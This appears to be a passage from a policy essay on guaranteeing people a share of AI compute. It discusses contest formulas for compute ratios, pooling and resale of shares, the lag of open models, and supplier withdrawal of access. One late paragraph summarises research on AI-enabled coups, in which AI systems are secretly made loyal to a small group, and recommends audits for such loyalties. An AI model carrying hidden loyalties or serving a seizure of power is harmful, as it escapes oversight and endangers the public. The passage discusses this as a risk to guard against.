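| 1 | 10 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 100 | 9% | 8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3% | 3% |

Better software doesn't help the slice holder against the rival, because he uses it too. By year 3 she may have a thousand times as much help with her tax return, but a 3% chance of beating him in a dispute.

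Someone might reply that extra compute brings diminishing returns. Altman's essay says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so multiplying compute by ten always adds the same amount of intelligence. This makes a lead in compute less valuable than it looks, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the chance of winning depends on the difference in intelligence, as in the second version of the contest formula:

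p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(ln y − ln x))) = 1 / (1 + (y/x)^k)

This is the ratio formula again, with k in place of r. Diminishing returns therefore protect the slice holder only if k is small, meaning that a given lead in intelligence has little effect on the outcome. With k = 0.5, the slice holder would still have a 14% chance in year 3. Altman also says the value of each further step in intelligence grows extremely fast, which suggests a large k.

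A fixed share avoids this decline, but the amount of public compute has to grow as fast as the total. To keep a tenth of all compute for the public, a government would need a tenth of the new chips every year. Even then, the guarantee would not stop one company from owning the rest. If eight billion people divided the public tenth equally, that company would have more than 70 billion times as much compute as each of them. No individual could compete with it, even though the ratio would not grow.

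A promised percentage of compute may be a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share as total compute grows. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. If the company's compute had grown 3.3 times a year, that amount would have been about 6% of its total after one year and less than 2% after two. Salvaggio says the team received 1–2%, on ageing hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it in 2024. The team had no way to enforce the promise even though its members worked inside the company.

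### Selling the share and pooling it

Altman's first proposal let people resell their compute, so it would be useful even to someone who needs rent money more than an AI model. But if many people sell, the distribution becomes unequal. Suppose a million people receive one unit each and 600,000 of them sell to ten companies in equal amounts. Each company then has 60,000 units, while each person who didn't sell has one.

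Russia tried something similar with ownership of its state companies. From 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares or sell. Many sold theirs for cash, and others gave them to investment funds that later disappeared. People knew little about what their vouchers were worth, and they would also know little about what a share of a future model's capacity was worth.

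A government could forbid people from selling their compute permanently but let them rent it out for a year at a time. They would get it back the next year, though anyone who rented it out every year would never have it to use. The government could also ban renting, which would treat compute like a vote, something people can't sell at all. A full ban would protect the floor on power, but someone with no use for AI would gain nothing from their share.

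People who resell their compute also get an income that depends on its price. If the price falls 30% a year, a fixed amount of compute that sells for $1,000 today will sell for $343 in three years. Altman's aims of making AI as cheap as possible and giving people a valuable asset therefore conflict, unless people own a share of a total that grows faster than the price falls.

Pooling helps more with power. Imagine that 100 million people own a tenth of a country's compute between them and the strongest company owns 30%. With r = 1, one person acting alone has practically no chance against the company. If all of them act together, their 10% against the company's 30% gives them a 25% chance of winning. But they would need an organisation to decide how to use the pool, and whoever ran it would have far more power than any member.

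Pooled ownership could also mean shares in companies. OpenAI's April paper proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms and could pay the returns to citizens. The paper did not specify how to finance the fund, but Gardels notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested a yearly levy of 2.5% of the market value of large companies, payable in shares. If the fund kept all the shares it received, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28.

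A shareholding is a fixed share of the companies, so its value keeps pace with theirs. It gives each citizen almost no control, because someone has to vote the fund's shares on everyone's behalf. Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* objects that OpenAI's paper proposes sharing the gains from AI after control has become concentrated, and says little about dispersing control. The objection is fair to the paper as written, although a fund with 22% of the votes could disperse some control if its managers answered to citizens. No detailed plan exists yet. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants for 14 projects, one of which will compare ownership models and develop a framework for a Right to AI, with results due in 2027.

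### How far behind is the free alternative?

Open-weight models, which some developers publish for anyone to download and run, already provide one kind of floor that no government set up. Since January 2026, the best of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

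The newsletter Interconnects says the lag on the same index has been roughly three to seven months since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. It cautions that such comparisons run every model in a simple standard setup, without the specialised software that developers train their models to use. The lag in everyday work could therefore differ.

If open models stay a fixed time behind the best models, they work as a relative threshold, because they improve whenever the best models do. Suppose the longest task that the best models can complete doubles every four months. A model four months behind can then complete tasks half as long, both this year and next year. This would be a much better guarantee than a fixed slice, but nobody has promised it, and developers who publish their models now may stop.

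An open model is also of little use to someone who has nothing to run it on. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which could make computing time expensive. Universal basic compute would therefore complement open models by giving people the capacity to run them.

### When safety is the reason for the gap

Some of the gap is deliberate. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities.

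Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of security can justify this gap in access. If everyone could use the full model, criminals could too, and people would be less secure. A household is better off if competent defenders use the full model to repair the software that the household relies on.

The restriction may not last long. If open-weight models reached Astra's level of cyber skill after four months, anyone could use a model with that skill by early 2027. Epoch's index measures general capability, so the lag for cyber skills could be shorter or longer.

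OpenAI also profits from deciding who gets the strongest models. In an article for Tech Policy Press, Paul Nemitz notes that the April paper combines stronger controls on some models with a "vibrant ecosystem of less powerful systems", which lets OpenAI control the frontier while smaller companies operate below it. OpenAI's financial interest is a good reason for someone else to decide which restrictions safety requires and who qualifies for an exception, though it doesn't show that the cyber restrictions are unnecessary.

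### Who can withdraw it?

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models after SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers. SpaceX develops the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cut-off date, which gave Cursor 76 days to prepare.

Cursor has a rich owner and can buy models from OpenAI's competitors, and its users can go to OpenAI directly, so the case is weak evidence that ordinary people would lose access to AI. But it shows that a supplier may cut off a customer because of who owns that customer. A person who got their basic compute from one company would depend on that company's goodwill, as the slave depends on the kindly master's.

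Some forms of guaranteed compute are easier to devalue or withdraw than others. Minutes' *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* compares the credits that OpenAI offered to policy researchers with a coupon for its own store. Such a coupon is worth whatever the store decides to sell for it. Compute that people could spend with any provider would be harder for one company to devalue. A law could also require long notice, a right for people to move their data and an appeal to a court. An open-weight model on a person's own computer is the hardest to withdraw, but it doesn't improve unless someone publishes a better one.

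Governments can also end public provision. According to New America, the US government has halted or cut funding for closing the gap in internet access while promoting AI use. Weeks argues that private compute credits could replace citizenship with dependence on companies, and that redistribution requires public legislation. Legislation at least gives people a vote on the terms, but it protects them only as long as a government has reason to keep it.

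### If rulers no longer need people's labour

Some researchers think AI could remove one of the main reasons governments keep such promises. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and states have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, economies and states will have less reason to serve people. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, for example, could ignore a general strike. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each company or ministry that replaces people with AI may only be trying to keep up with its rivals.

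Oil states offer a rough comparison, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue in a public fund. This suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway still needs its nurses, engineers and police officers, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone's work.

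Pensioners are another counterexample. The economy no longer depends on their labour, yet many governments protect their incomes well because pensioners vote. Workers also support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position, people would have to protect their incomes by voting, without workers' support.

A more hopeful reply is that the guarantee would become cheap as the economy grew. If basic compute cost 5% of a country's output and the economy grew tenfold, the same quantity would cost 0.5%, and even a government with little concern for its citizens might keep paying. This holds for a fixed quantity of compute, whose value falls relative to the economy. A fixed share would keep costing the same proportion of the total, so the government would need a stronger reason to honour the guarantee.

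*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them or at least stand aside. A leader with AI systems loyal only to him would need far fewer people. So would a small group that had secretly made a government's AI systems loyal to itself, or that had sole access to the best AI for planning and cyberattacks.

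Current AI systems can't run an army, and the same tools could help journalists and judges detect a plot. Both facts make a coup less likely for now, but the second helps only if the journalists and judges have tools about as good as the plotters'. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. Sharing capabilities this way would limit the gap between institutions, and it is compatible with keeping dangerous cyber tools from the general public. Giving each citizen a share of compute would do little to stop a coup.

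If the argument about labour is even partly right, people have the most leverage to secure a guarantee while employers and governments still need them. Under the levy Altman suggested, the fund would own only about 22% of the companies after ten years. If workers lost their leverage at that point, the fund would need the government's continued support to collect the rest.
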